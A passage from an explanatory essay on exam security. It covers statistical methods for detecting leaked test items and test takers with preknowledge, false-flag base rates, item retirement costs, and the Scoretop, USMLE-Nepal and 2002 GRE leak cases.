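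Errors in the list weaken the comparison. If the person also knows 30% of the supposedly secure items, Z falls from 2.9 to 1.6. Toton and Maynes cite a more elaborate method by Belov that still performed well when up to 15% of the supposedly secure items had leaked, but not when 30% had. A single list is also not enough if different groups bought different questions.

An agency without a list of leaked questions can look for people who get hard questions right and easy ones wrong. Toton and Maynes consider such checks less powerful than those that use a list. The checks also flag odd results of every kind. Someone who was ill for the first half of the test, or who studied an unusual syllabus, may look much like someone who memorized a few hard questions.

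### Answers that come too fast

A computer can record how long each answer takes. Speed alone proves little, since people who guess are fast too, but guessers are mostly wrong. Toton and Maynes therefore compared each answer with the answers of people who had no preknowledge and got the same result on the same item:

z = (log of the person's time − average log time) / standard deviation of the log times

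The average and standard deviation come from the comparison group's correct answers if the person answered correctly, and from its wrong answers if the person answered wrongly. On one of the disclosed items, the unprepared students' correct answers had an average log time of 4.71, or about 111 seconds, with a standard deviation of 0.43. Someone who answered it correctly in 30 seconds would have a z of −3.0.

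One fast answer is weak evidence of preknowledge, so the researchers used a program to group students by the similarity of all their z values, without using any information about who had seen which questions. The program correctly sorted 68 of the 70 students with complete data, including all 24 honest students. It placed the other two, who had preknowledge, in the honest group.

This was an easy test of the method. The prepared students knew almost half of the items, had seen them minutes earlier and had no reason to hide it. They also made up about two thirds of the sample. The program raised no false alarms, but with only 24 honest students in the sample, the true rate could be as high as 12%.

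The method also needs a comparison group that hasn't seen the items. When the researchers compared everyone with the whole sample, which included the prepared students, the number of suspiciously fast answers fell from 521 to 57. Toton and Maynes suggest drawing the comparison group from the first day of testing or from the trial stage. They argue that someone who rushes through the test and then spends the leftover time on a single question would still stand out. But a careful cheat could wait a plausible time before every answer.

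*Detection of Two-Way Outliers in Multivariate Data and Application to Cheating Detection* (2019) models answers and response times together to look for both leaked items and the people who know them. It attributes any departure from normal behaviour to preknowledge, a strong assumption, though an agency can check it on data from before any leak. The paper still treats the results as warnings that need confirmation from other evidence.

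### Matching answers

People who learn from the same leaked list tend to give the same answers. Shared mistakes are stronger evidence of this than shared right answers, which are weak evidence because two strong students will agree on nearly everything. One of the simplest measures, in *The Detection of Cheating on E-Exams in Higher Education*, is the share of a person's answers that are identical to those of the most similar other test taker. Better measures take into account how many matches to expect from two people of that ability.

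Errors in a leaked answer key can be especially good evidence of who used it. Thieves often steal questions without the official answers and work out their own. If the agency finds such a key, it can mark each test with both the real key and the thieves' version, and look for people who score much higher on the second. Suppose the leaked key has ten errors, and an honest person has a 15% chance of choosing each of those wrong answers. The chance that an honest person would match at least nine of the ten is about 1 in 3 million. This assumes that the mistakes are independent, which they may not be if people share a teacher or if some wrong answers are especially tempting.

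Adaptive tests make these comparisons harder because two people usually share too few items. This low overlap protects the test from theft, but it also makes it difficult to detect people who benefit from stolen items.

### How many flags are false

Suppose 100,000 people take a test and 1% of them, or 1,000, have preknowledge. A check picks out half of these and wrongly flags 0.1% of the other 99,000. The agency then has 500 true flags and 99 false ones, so about one in six of the people it flags is innocent. The table shows how this depends on how common cheating is and how often the check goes wrong, assuming that it always catches half of the cheats:

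| Share with preknowledge | Honest people flagged | True flags | False flags | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.1% | 5,000 | 90 | 98% |
| 1% | 0.1% | 500 | 99 | 83% |
| 1% | 1% | 500 | 990 | 34% |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 50 | 100 | 33% |

The agency rarely knows what share of test takers has preknowledge, so it can't say what fraction of its flags are right. If one person in 1,000 has preknowledge and the method detects half of such people, a false-alarm rate of 0.1% means that a flagged person has about a one-in-three chance of having preknowledge. The agency may misread that rate as a 99.9% chance that the person cheated.

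A second kind of evidence helps a great deal. If the agency also requires an unusual match with other people's answers, and this check flags 80% of the remaining cheats and 1% of the remaining honest people, 400 true flags and about one false one remain. This works only if the two checks go wrong for unrelated reasons. A fast, able student who took the same crash course as many others might fail both.

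The agency can also set a much higher threshold, though it will then miss more cheats. Or it can start with people it already has reason to suspect, such as the customers of a website that sold live questions.

### Scoretop

In 2008, the Graduate Management Admission Council (GMAC), which owns the GMAT business-school test, had a list of customers of the website Scoretop. The site had sold "VIP access" for $30 a month over five years, according to FairTest's *GMAT Cheating Scandal Illustrates Computerized Testing Vulnerability* (2008). Users could see GMAT questions there, some still in use, apparently supplied by people who had memorized them. GMAC sued the operators for copyright infringement and won a default judgment of about $2.3 million. It also took over the site's domain name and a computer hard drive. FairTest reported that more than 6,000 applicants might lose their scores.

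GMAC eventually cancelled the scores of 84 test takers. According to GMAC's *Graduate Management Admission Council Completes Investigation of GMAT Test Takers* (2008), 12 of them had posted live questions, and GMAC barred them from the test for at least three years. The other 72 had written on the site that they saw its questions on their own exam, and GMAC let them retake the test. GMAC notified the schools that had received the cancelled scores.

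These cancellations relied heavily on what people had written, so they probably carried a much lower risk of false accusation than a purely statistical check. Someone might still have boasted of seeing a question they only half recognized. GMAC said it had also analysed registration and exam records. The 84 were only about 1.4% of the users FairTest counted, and a subscriber who saw a live question but didn't mention it may well have kept their score.

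GMAC later played down how much the site had helped. Rudner, its chief psychometrician, wrote in the 2010 article *GMAT Cheating* that the collections contained very few live questions and that most users gained little or nothing. The site's owner had made up many of the testimonials. A typical testimonial might claim that the writer saw four of the special questions. On a 40-item section, knowing four items would raise a score from 60% to 64%, a gain of less than two questions.

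Rudner was trying to discourage people from buying questions, so he had a reason to describe them as useless. FairTest, which campaigns against such tests, had the opposite incentive, and blamed the reuse of the same pool for weeks at a time. Neither account gives the two important numbers, which are how many live items were on the site at any one time and how large the pool was. But if nearly all the questions were old, as Rudner wrote, the list can't have helped buyers much.

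### The scores linked to Nepal

Doctors must pass the United States Medical Licensing Examination (USMLE) to practise in the United States. On 31 January 2024, the USMLE program announced that it had found "a pattern of anomalous exam performance associated with Nepal". It said that highly irregular patterns can indicate prior access to secret exam content, and that it was invalidating the scores of the people concerned. A headline in MaroonMed's *Giri v. National Board of Medical Examiners*, which collects the court filings, puts their number at 832.

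The invalidations had consequences beyond the exam because foreign graduates need to pass Step 1 and the knowledge part of Step 2 to have their qualifications certified in the United States, as ECFMG's *Statement on Invalidation of USMLE Examination Scores* (2024) pointed out the same day. South China Morning Post's *‘Discrimination’: Nepal doctors outraged after US licensing exam invalidates their scores* quoted a doctor who already had this certificate and no longer knew whether she could enter a training programme.

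USMLE (2024) set special rules for the group. Each person had 15 days to choose between a free retake and asking for reconsideration. Anyone who did neither lost the score permanently and could not take any Step for three years. Anyone who failed a retake received the same suspension, and anyone who failed again after the suspension was permanently banned. If a staff committee denied a request for reconsideration, the person could appeal, but only in writing and without new documents. The appeal committee would overrule the staff committee only if its decision was clearly contrary to the weight of the evidence.

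Under the same rules, doubts about a score do not necessarily mean that the test taker broke them, or did so knowingly. A student might buy practice questions that look legal, or use a study group's notes, without knowing that they contain live items. The score would still be too weak as evidence of the student's medical knowledge, but a retake with new questions would measure it without anyone having to prove guilt.

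But a retake carries risk for honest people. Suppose a competent doctor has a 90% chance of passing each Step and has to retake all three. The chance of failing at least one is 27%, and a single failure means a three-year suspension. The first retakes were also months away. USMLE (2024) scheduled Step 1 for 14 August, Step 2 for 27 September and Step 3 for 12 and 13 December, at a limited number of centres.

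In the same document, from June, USMLE said that everyone it had flagged had irregularities expected in "fewer than 1 in 100 million cases" under normal conditions. At that rate, a million honest test takers would produce fewer than 0.01 false flags on average, so chance is not a serious explanation if the figure is anywhere near right.

However, the figure comes from a statistical model, and nobody could check it directly without data from hundreds of millions of honest tests. A model that is accurate for one case in 1,000 may be badly wrong for much rarer ones, for instance because people who trained together make the same mistakes. The figure also does not show how a person came to know the questions. It is strong evidence that something unusual happened but weaker evidence of what each person did.

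Latika Giri, a doctor from Kathmandu, sued the National Board of Medical Examiners (NBME), which develops and administers the exam, on 12 February 2024. The suit alleged discrimination and listed a demand of $80 million. According to The Hospitalist, Giri argued that the board had broken its own procedures by invalidating scores before test takers could respond. The special rules do provide for responses only after invalidation. But USMLE's ordinary rules allow it to adopt other procedures in unusual cases, including those that involve several people, and it had relied on this clause.

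Others objected to publicly naming a country. The America Nepal Medical Foundation, or ANMF (2024), agreed that wrongdoers should be held accountable but protested that the statement involved the entire nation. More than 2,700 people signed a petition saying the statement cast suspicion on the large majority of Nepali doctors who had succeeded honestly. The doctor quoted in the South China Morning Post feared that training programmes would avoid Nepali applicants altogether.

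I think this last objection is the strongest, even if the statistics were sound. A programme could see from an applicant's transcript whether USMLE still considered a score valid, so it had little need to know where the pattern came from. USMLE may have wanted to explain itself to the public or deter others, but some of the harm fell on people it had no reason to doubt.

Judge Christopher Cooper heard the case on 21 February 2024 and refused to restore the scores while it continued. He also declined, for the time being, to let Giri sue on behalf of the whole group. In January 2025 he dismissed the suit. He found that Giri and a second doctor, Swechha Shrestha, had given up their claims by signing release forms, and that they had not stated a valid discrimination claim in any case (Bloomberg Law, *Nepali Test-Takers Fail in Bias Suit Against Medical Examiners*, 2025). Neither finding required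 him to decide whether either doctor had seen the questions beforehand.

### Cancelling scores and banning people

Agencies do not have to prove cheating to cancel a score. GMAC and USMLE require only a good-faith reason to question the score's validity, and Rudner wrote that the courts have accepted this. The low standard is defensible when the result is a free retake, but harder to defend when the agency also reports the cancellation to a university or employer, who may assume the test taker cheated.

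GMAC now tries to act before anyone else sees the score. Its *Fairness First* (2025) says that more than 90% of GMAC's cancellations happen before release, that schools never see those scores, and that GMAC may offer a free retake if its review is inconclusive. Candidates have seven days to appeal. In the example above, free retakes for all 599 flagged people would require the agency to provide 599 extra sittings, and the 99 innocent people would lose some time instead of their reputations.

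The penalties for proven misconduct are much heavier. USMLE (2026) describes bans of up to five years, notes on transcripts, and reports to a data bank that state medical boards routinely check before they license a doctor. Toton and Maynes mention a 2010 case in which 139 physicians had their certification suspended for seeking or sharing exam questions through preparation courses.

Such penalties should deter people who need the score for a career, provided they think they might get caught. A student who has spent years qualifying as a doctor has a lot to lose from even a small chance of a five-year ban. Agencies can't easily tell how many people the penalties deter, because they don't see who decided not to cheat, and GMAC admits that a few cheaters may leave no evidence.

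The threat deters professional harvesters much less, because they don't need a good score and will hardly mind if the agency cancels it. The checks described here usually won't identify them either, because a person who is seeing the questions for the first time has no preknowledge. A ban stops one harvester from coming back, but an organized group can send somebody else.

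## Detecting that a question has leaked

A stolen question is easier to detect than the harvester who took it, because once enough test takers know the question in advance, more of them get it right than their ability would predict.

Item drift is a change over time in how hard an item is for people of the same ability. Leaks are one cause, and Glas's *Item Parameter Estimation and Item Fit Analysis* also lists a changed curriculum, a move from paper to computer, and low motivation during the trial stage. If students don't try hard on items that don't count, those items will seem to become easier once they are scored. The digital SAT largely avoids this by hiding its trial items among the scored ones.

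A change in who takes the test can look like drift, because a more able group gets more items right. *Item Quality Control in Educational Testing* therefore advises against simply monitoring the percentage of right answers.

An item's position also affects how hard it looks. If an agency moves an item from fifth place to last in a timed test, the item will look harder because some people run out of time and guess. Moving it back will make it look easier. An agency should therefore compare answers given when the item was in similar positions.

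Better teaching usually makes every item on a topic easier, whereas a leak affects whichever items the thieves saw. The two also affect weak and strong test takers differently. Suppose a share ψ (psi) of test takers know an item and always get it right, while everyone else answers as before. The overall chance of a right answer becomes:

ψ + (1 − ψ)P

If 30% of test takers already know the answer to the four-option item from earlier (a = 1, b = 0, c = 0.25), the success rate rises from 34% to 54% for people with θ = −2, but only from 80% to 86% for those with θ = 1. If better teaching instead lowered the item's difficulty enough to give average test takers the same gain, the success rate would rise to only 40% for people with θ = −2, and to 88% for those with θ = 1.

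In the three-parameter model, this kind of leak looks exactly like a rise in the guessing parameter, here from 0.25 to 0.475. *Automatic- and Transformer-Based Automatic Item Generation*, a review, cites several studies in which leaked items became easier and separated strong from weak test takers less well. But adaptive tests seldom give an item to people far below its level, so agencies have few of the answers that would best distinguish a leak from better teaching. Glas (2003), in *Quality control of online calibration in computerized assessment*, found that statistical tests were good at detecting that an item had changed, but that it could be difficult to tell which of its parameters had changed.

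### Comparing expected and actual results

To monitor an item, the agency estimates each test taker's ability and calculates p, that person's chance of getting the item right if it has not leaked. It then takes the most recent answers, adds up the values of p to get the expected number of right answers, and compares this with the actual number:

z = (right answers − Σp) / √(Σp(1 − p))

The result, z, is the number of standard errors by which the group's correct answers exceed the expected number. If everyone has a 50% chance of getting the item right and 65 of the last 100 people did, z is (65 − 50)/5, or 3. An item that has not changed will reach 3 by chance in about one check in 740.

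The success rate rises from 50% to 65% if 30% of test takers know the item. If only 10% know it, the rate rises to 55%, and the agency needs 900 answers before the difference amounts to three standard errors. The general formula is 9p / (ψ²(1 − p)), which gives these numbers of answers:

| Share who know the item | 25% would normally get it right | 50% would | 90% would |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 33 | 100 | 900 |
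| 10% | 300 | 900 | 8,100 |
| 5% | 1,200 | 3,600 | 32,400 |

Small leaks take longest to detect because halving the share of people who know an item quadruples the number of answers needed. Leaks of easy items are also hard to detect, since most of the people who know the leaked answer would have got it right anyway. The numbers in the table give only an even chance of crossing the threshold. For a 90% chance of catching the leak listed at 900 answers, the agency would need about 1,800.

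The GRE gave 350 computer tests a day in 1994, so 21 people a day would see an item with an exposure rate of 0.06. Collecting 900 answers to that item would take 43 days, most of the life of a 60-day pool, compared with 13 days at an exposure rate of 0.20. A low exposure rate makes a leak less likely but also harder to detect. Zara (2006), in *Defining Item Compromise*, warns that exposure and compromise are related but not the same. An item may stay secret after thousands of viewings, or leak after ten if one person photographs it.

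### Adding up small differences

Veerkamp and Glas (2000), in *Detection of Known Items in Adaptive Testing*, borrowed a method from industrial quality control called the cumulative sum, or CUSUM. The agency re-estimates the item's difficulty as new answers come in and divides any drop by its standard error to get z. The standard CUSUM rule then keeps a running total:

new total = max(0, old total + z − k)

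The agency flags the item if the total exceeds a threshold h. Subtracting k each time stops ordinary luck from building up. The total can't fall below zero, so a run of poor results doesn't hide a later leak. Common settings in quality control are k = 0.5 and h = 5. If five batches of answers give z values of 0.2, 1.1, 0.7, 1.6 and 1.9, the totals after each batch are 0, 0.6, 0.8, 1.9 and 3.3. No single batch is remarkable, but the total is two thirds of the way to the threshold.

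The same rule works with z values calculated from success rates. If 10% of test takers already know an item that half would normally get right, the success rate in a batch of 100 answers will average one standard error above the expected rate. An agency that acts only when a single batch reaches three standard errors will wait for about 44 batches, or 4,400 answers. The CUSUM rule needs only about ten batches, and it gives a false alarm about once in 940 batches instead of once in 740. With a pool of 500 items and 350 tests a day of 30 items each, the CUSUM rule still gives a false alarm about every nine days.

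In *Sequential detection of compromised items*, Choe, Zhang and Chang (2018) point out two problems with re-estimating an item's difficulty after every batch: it takes a lot of computing, and there may be too few new answers to do it well.

### Looking for a sudden change

Zhang (2014), in *A Sequential Procedure for Detecting Compromised Items in the Item Pool*, proposed a simpler test that compares an item's most recent answers with its earlier ones. The computer calculates the success rate in a moving window of recent answers, subtracts the earlier rate, and divides by the standard error of the difference. It repeats the test with each new answer. The window makes a leak easier to detect because answers given after the leak fill a larger share of it than of the full record. If an item leaks after 160 people have seen it, the next 40 answers make up a fifth of all 200 answers but four-fifths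 of the last 50.

Because the computer checks each item so often, a cutoff with a 5% false-alarm rate per check would eventually flag most of the pool. Agencies therefore simulate tests without leaks and choose a cutoff that few items ever cross.

This statistical test can also flag a question when the ability of the test takers changes. In *Monitoring Items in Real Time to Enhance CAT Security*, Zhang and Li (2016) replaced the earlier success rate with the rate expected from the test takers' estimated abilities. This version missed far fewer leaks when only a few items, such as five, had leaked.

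Liu and colleagues designed a method to also catch gradual leaks. It fits an S-shaped curve to the daily share of wrong answers and tests whether that share is falling. It uses all the data instead of a moving window and estimates when the leak began.

They tried it on a simulated 40-item test that 500 people a day took for 30 days, with a pool of 400 items. Twenty thieves took the test in the first four days and each memorized ten items. Knowledge of these items then spread at a speed λ. The last column of the table is a rough calculation from their model, assuming that 50 people a day answer each item:

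| λ per day | Days until half know the item | Leaked items caught | Average delay in days | Share who know the item by then | Answers from people who knew it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 14 | 94% | 17.5 | 58% | 290 |
| 0.1 | 7 | 99.9% | 10.6 | 65% | 200 |
| 0.3 | 2.3 | 99.9% | 4.7 | 76% | 110 |
| 0.5 | 1.4 | 99% | 3.5 | 82% | 90 |
| 1.5 | 0.5 | 99% | 5.0 | 100% | 210 |

The method wrongly flagged between 4% and 8% of the secure items, most of them easy ones. Almost everyone gets an easy item right, so a few days of better-than-usual results can look like a leak even when they are due to chance.

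Liu and colleagues argue that the long delays in detecting slow leaks matter less, because a smaller share of test takers know the item when the method flags it. But by the time it was flagged, the slowest leak had affected about three times as many answers as the leak with λ = 0.5. The fastest leak is an exception, probably because the method needs four days of data to start. By then almost everyone knew the items stolen on the first day, so there was little evidence of how hard those items used to be.

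In the same study, Zhang's method flagged more than 70% of the secure items in every simulation, despite a nominal false-alarm rate of 5%. This would be expected if the 5% applied to each of hundreds of checks, and Zhang's procedure depends on choosing a stricter cutoff. The fairest comparison is for slow leaks that began at random times, with settings at which each method wrongly flagged about 2% of secure items. In that comparison, Zhang's method caught 37% of the leaks and the new method caught 68%.

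Liu and colleagues also applied their method to about 10 days of answers from the real adaptive test that changed its pool every 10 days. It flagged 32 of the 2,905 items, which they took as a sign that the test was rather secure. But at a 5% false-alarm rate, about 145 flags would be expected even if nothing had leaked. The method must have been much less sensitive over this short period than in the simulation, so it may have missed real leaks.

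### Adding response times

Response times can reveal both leaked items and test takers with preknowledge. In Toton and Maynes' experiment, unprepared students took about 111 seconds to answer one item correctly. If 10% of test takers knew that item and answered it in 20 seconds, the average log time would fall by 0.17, or three standard errors after 57 answers. If half of test takers normally got the item right, an agency looking only at right and wrong answers would need 900 answers to see a change of three standard errors.

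This advantage shrinks if people who know the item slow down. If they wait 60 seconds before answering, the agency needs about 440 answers. Ordinary changes can also shorten response times. For example, people rush when an item comes near the end of a timed test, although they also tend to get it wrong more often.

Choe and colleagues tested this approach on a simulated 30-item test with 2,000 test takers and a real pool of 500 items. On average, 120 people saw each item. About a quarter of the pool leaked, each item after 40 to 100 people had seen it. In their first study, 15% to 35% of later test takers knew any given leaked item. By the formula above, if 15% know an item that half would normally get right, the agency needs 400 answers to detect the leak from success rates alone, more than three times as many as the average item received.

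The researchers combined success rates and response times in several ways. Flagging an item when either signal was strong worked as well as merging the two into one statistic, and both methods did better than a stricter rule that required evidence from both signals. Choe (2017) reports in his thesis, *Advancements in test security*, that adding response times made detection markedly better than using right and wrong answers alone.

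Choe and colleagues recommend a moving window of only two answers if few people know the item, and the largest available window if many do. In the earlier arithmetic, small leaks needed more answers, but a small window probably works better here because an extremely fast right answer is suspicious by itself, and averaging it with ordinary answers hides it. In the simulation, people who knew an item took about 8.5 seconds on average and were right 99.9% of the time. Real cheats who are slower or less certain would be harder to spot.

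Later methods also use response times. In *A Statistical Test for the Detection of Item Compromise*, van der Linden and Belov count how many of the suspiciously timed answers to an item are correct. *Detecting Compromised Items With Response Times Using a Bayesian Change-Point Approach* (2024) found that response times made detection faster and more accurate.

As with checks on individuals, many flags are false if leaks are rare. Choe and colleagues give an example in which 5.5% of items have leaked, and the detector flags 90% of those but also 5% of the secure ones. In a pool of 500, the agency would flag about 25 leaked items and 24 secure ones, so only about half of the flags would be correct.

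An agency can also set its standard for the whole pool. *Item Quality Control in Educational Testing* proposes a rule that estimates each item's chance of having changed, then flags as few items as possible while keeping the expected share of changed items among the unflagged ones below a limit, such as 1%.

Suppose that 480 items each have a 0.5% chance of having changed, 15 have a 10% chance and five have an 80% chance. The expected number of changed items is 7.9, or about 1.6% of the pool. Flagging four of the five most suspicious items lowers the expected share in the rest of the pool to 0.95%, which meets the standard, so the rule stops there. But the remaining pool still contains an item that has probably leaked, so an agency that uses this rule should also review any item with a high individual risk.

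### Why leaked items hide one another

Leaked items raise people's ability estimates as well as their results on those items. The higher estimates raise the predicted chance that these people will answer correctly, so their right answers look less suspicious.

Suppose that all test takers have average ability and would normally get half of the items on a fixed test right, but 30% of them have bought a list of leaked items. If the list contains one item, the agency needs about 100 answers to that item to detect the leak. If it covers 30% of the test, buyers score 65% and look more able than they are, and the agency needs about 200 answers to each leaked item. If it covers 70% of the test, roughly what 20 harvesters could collect from the evenly used 500-item pool, buyers score 85% and the agency needs about 950 answers to each. The largest leaks can therefore be harder to detect item by item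 than much smaller ones.

The leak also makes the secure items look harder. With 70% of the test leaked, the computer predicts that the whole group will get about 60% of the secure items right, but it gets only 50% right. A monitor that checks only for items becoming easier will miss this. If the agency updates its difficulty values from these results, it will record the secure items as harder than they are, and people who get them right later will receive too much credit.

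Comparing an item's recent success rate with its earlier one avoids much of the problem on a fixed test, because the comparison doesn't depend on ability estimates. It works less well on an adaptive test, where buyers get harder items because their ability estimates are inflated. Buyers do worse than genuinely able people on the hard items they haven't seen in advance, which lowers those items' success rates and can hide that some other people have seen them.

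An agency that has identified leaked items can remove the affected answers and estimate people's abilities again. Liu and colleagues could usually estimate the start of a leak to within about a day, and leaving out answers given after that point improved their simulated ability estimates. But in the simulated thefts, removing those answers could leave as few as 22 of the 40 items. With only 22 items left, the standard error of a score would rise by about 35% if the lost items were as informative as the rest.

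### Evidence from outside the test

Statistical monitoring works poorly for small exams. On the licensing exam with 500 candidates, even an item with an exposure rate of 0.20 gets only 100 answers. Johnson, Rankin and colleagues (2019) mention two other warning signs of a leak: candidates report that items are available, or scores rise sharply while candidates spend less time on the exam. The second sign can reveal a large leak even if the agency has too few answers to identify which items leaked.

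Agencies can also search websites for distinctive phrases from their items. A match can reveal a leak before it affects any results, though it doesn't show how many people have read the item. Sellers can avoid simple searches by paraphrasing items, translating them or posting photographs, and many also use private chat groups. An item may therefore have leaked even if a search finds nothing.

Buying a leaked collection gives the agency a list of items to check, along with any mistakes in the sellers' answer key, but it also pays the thieves. Sellers may mix live items with old or invented ones to make the collection look larger, or keep the newest items for customers they trust.

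However an agency finds a list, it can compare results on the listed items with results on the rest of the test. Alpine Testing's *Deep Dive Into Test Security* (2021) includes this comparison among its checks on individuals, but it also works for all test takers together. Suppose test takers got 60% of both groups of items right before the list appeared, and afterwards they get 72% of the listed items and 62% of the others right. If the 2-point gain on the other items reflects an abler group, about 10 of the 12 points gained on the listed items are probably due to the leak.

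An agency can also mark its items so that a leaked copy shows where it came from. One test centre might get a word problem about 36 apples and another the same problem about 38. Ten items with two versions each give 1,024 combinations, so a complete copy could identify one of 1,024 centres. But someone who remembers a third of the items would reveal only about three of the ten marks, which would narrow the search to an eighth of the centres. A list that combines several thieves' memories would mix the marks. The agency would also have to check that the versions are equally hard.

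A decoy is an invented question that the agency plants in a leaked collection with a wrong answer marked as correct. The agency then includes the question, unscored, in the live test. Suppose that 15% of honest test takers would choose that wrong answer. If 5% of all test takers follow the planted key, the share choosing it rises to about 19%, and the agency can detect the change after about 640 answers. It would need 3,600 answers to detect the same 5% using leaked answers on an ordinary item that half of test takers would normally get right.

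The decoy works better because few people choose that answer by chance. But an honest student might find the collection while looking for practice questions and learn something false from a testing agency. Each decoy also takes an unscored place that the agency could have given to a trial item. If sellers discover the trick, they can warn their customers to ignore the question.

### The GRE in Asia in 2002

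On 6 August 2002, ETS announced it would suspend the computerized GRE General Test in China, Hong Kong, Taiwan and South Korea from 1 October. ETS said in its press release, which CERNET (2002) reproduced, that an investigation had found several Asian-language websites offering questions from live versions of the test. According to The Dartmouth's *Cheating scandal rocks GRE, ETS* (2002), people had posted questions they remembered from the test, which ran six days a week.

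ETS had also compared score changes in 40 countries. Carole Beere, who chaired the GRE board, told CBS News that scores had risen significantly "in only these countries", meaning the four places where ETS suspended the test. Citing the Chronicle of Higher Education, the student newspaper The Lantern reported that the rises were significant only in the verbal section and reached 100 points in China.

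The two kinds of evidence support each other. The websites showed that live questions were circulating, and scores rose where many people could read Chinese or Korean. A general improvement in the test takers or a change in the test would probably have raised scores in other countries too. But better vocabulary teaching in these places could have contributed, and the averages don't show who had used the websites.

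Some Chinese students felt that ETS had branded them as cheats. Lu Jie, a graduate of Tsinghua University, said in the South China Morning Post's *Students angry at US test changes* that "the percentage of cheats is not especially big". If the national average really rose by 100 points, that claim is hard to believe unless something else caused much of the rise. Even if each reader of the websites gained 200 points, half of the test takers would have had to read them. If only one in ten did, each would have had to gain 1,000 points on a scale that spans 600. Many readers might not have known that the questions were still in use, though, so there may have been fewer deliberate cheats than readers.

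The investigation took a year, according to Government Technology's *GRE Probe Reveals Online Answers*. A sudden rise of 100 points would have been visible much sooner, because if 1,000 people a month take the test in one country and their scores have a standard deviation of 100, the monthly average has a standard error of about 3 points. The rise may have been gradual, and ETS probably also needed time to establish the cause and decide what to do.

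The South China Morning Post reported that people could still take the computer test until 1 October. Unless ETS changed the questions before then, anyone who had read the websites had eight weeks to use what they had learned. After that, candidates in the four places could take a paper test with no repeated questions on 23 November or 15 March. This was much safer, but two test dates were far less convenient than testing six days a week, including for people who had never visited the websites.

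About five years later, an ETS spokesman told The Harvard Crimson that ETS was watching score levels around the world for major changes that might signal a security problem. This monitoring should catch another leak as large as the one in 2002, but smaller leaks will hardly affect an average. If 300 of a country's 30,000 test takers each gain 100 points, the national average rises by one point.

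## Retiring, replacing and publishing questions

When an item leaks or has been in use for a long time, the agency can retire, rest or revise it. Retiring an item removes it from live use permanently. A rested item comes back later with the same wording and statistics. Revising an item, for instance by changing its numbers, creates a new item that may be easier or harder and should go through its own trial. Agencies normally retire an item before publishing it for anyone to read, but they can also retire one and keep it secret.

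### When to retire an item

The simplest rule is to retire an item after a set number of viewings, since this only requires counting. The exam company PSI gives the example of an exam with 1,500 candidates. If the owner wants no question viewed more than 500 times, the pool must be three times as long as the test. PSI warns against doing this on a very small exam. With 50 candidates a year, a second form would leave only 25 answers per item, too few for reliable statistics.

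The number of times an item has been viewed is a poor guide to whether it has leaked, as Zara warned. Suppose, as before, that each viewer has a 1 in 10,000 chance of posting the item online. If items were retired after 5,000 viewings, 61% would still be secret. But if the 50th viewer posted an item, it would stay in use for another 4,950 viewings.

Some programmes replace questions according to time in use instead. According to the National Academies' *A Pragmatic Future for NAEP* (2022), the National Assessment typically uses an item in four rounds of testing, so about 50 of the 200 items in an assessment are new each time. Gorham's *Examining Changes in Item Difficulty Estimates Across Years* (2005) analysed the American nursing licence exam by its quarterly pools. A pool taken out of use after a quarter may return later. ETS kept the first adaptive GRE pool in use for about 11 months,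 according to Motz.

A time limit makes sense because a stolen item keeps spreading even if few people see it on the test. But it doesn't account for how often the agency uses each item. At 350 tests a day, an item with an exposure rate of 0.20 appears in 4,200 tests over 60 days, and one with a rate of 0.025 appears in 525. If 60 days is right for the first item, it is probably too short for the second.

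Retiring secret items only after a statistical alarm keeps them in use for longer. The CUSUM rule described earlier gave about 40 false alarms a year in a pool of 500 items. If each item cost $1,000 to replace, retiring all 40 would waste $40,000. The agency could avoid most of that by suspending a flagged item while staff investigate. Delay is a bigger problem, because the rule needs about 1,000 answers to detect that 10% of test takers know an item, and far more if only 2% do.

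An agency that waits for proof that an item is circulating, such as an exact copy on a website, will rarely retire an item that is still secret. But the proof often comes late, and may never come if the sellers use private chats. Agencies can also be slow to act on it. ETS kept giving the computerized GRE for about two weeks after it received Kaplan's list.

Zara counts an item as compromised only if its results have changed and there is good reason to think that its content has spread or that too many people have seen it. I think this standard is too strict for deciding when to retire an item. Once an exact copy is public, waiting for the results to change saves the agency perhaps $1,000 and makes more scores unreliable. Zara also distinguishes between an item that has leaked and a leak that materially raises scores, which is more useful here. An agency can retire a single leaked item from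 a long test without cancelling anyone's result.

Von Davier and colleagues say that experts at Duolingo decide which items to retire, using a dashboard that shows each item's age and exposure, among other things. A sensible policy for most agencies would be to retire an item when there is proof of a leak, rest it when an alarm suggests one, and limit each item's viewings or time in use in case a leak goes undetected.

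### How many new items an agency needs

If N people take a test each year and each sees L items, the agency uses N × L viewings. If it retires every item after v viewings, the number of new items it needs each year is:

N × L / v

An agency that gives a 30-item test to 100,000 people a year and retires each item after 5,000 viewings must replace 3,000,000/5,000, or 600 items a year, regardless of the size of its pool. If it uses its items evenly, an item lasts ten months in a pool of 500 and two and a half years in a pool of 1,500. The larger pool lowers the overlap between tests but gives each leaked item more time to spread.

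*Some Useful Cost-Benefit Criteria for Evaluating Computer-based Test Delivery Models and Systems* (Luecht, 2005) puts the typical cost of writing, editing, trying out and publishing an item at between several hundred dollars and more than $1,500. At $500 to $1,500 each, 600 items a year would cost $300,000 to $900,000, or $3 to $9 per test taker. These are 2005 prices, so the cost would be higher now unless software has brought it down.

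The table shows what other limits would cost at $1,000 per item. The last two columns again use an assumed 1 in 10,000 chance that each viewer posts the item.

| Viewings allowed per item | New items a year | Cost per test taker | Chance that someone posts the item before it retires | Share of viewings that come after a post |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 6,000 | $60 | 5% | 2% |
| 1,000 | 3,000 | $30 | 10% | 5% |
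| 5,000 | 600 | $6 | 39% | 21% |
| 20,000 | 150 | $1.50 | 86% | 57% |

Lowering the limit from 5,000 viewings to 1,000 would cost another $24 per person and reduce the share of viewings after a post from 21% to 5%. The share of answers from people who knew the item would be lower than this, because not everyone reads every post.

The cost per test taker, L/v times the price of an item, is the same for a small programme as for a large one, but for a paper test it depends on how many people sit the same form. Discarding a 30-item form after a single morning's use costs 30 cents per person if 100,000 people sit it, and $60 if only 500 do. Wainer (2000), in *CATs*, similarly contrasts paper tests, whose cost per person falls as more people take them, with continuous tests, which need more items as their volume grows.

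New items also have to pass a trial. About half of new National Assessment items fail it, according to the National Academies, although the agency may revise them and try again. At that rate, the agency would have to try 1,200 items to get 600. If 1,000 people answered each one, as on the digital SAT, every test taker would have to answer 12 trial items on top of the 30 that count. Trial viewings also give people a chance to copy the items. If these viewings count towards the limit of 5,000, each item has only 4,000 left for scored use, and the agency needs 750 new items a year instead of 600.

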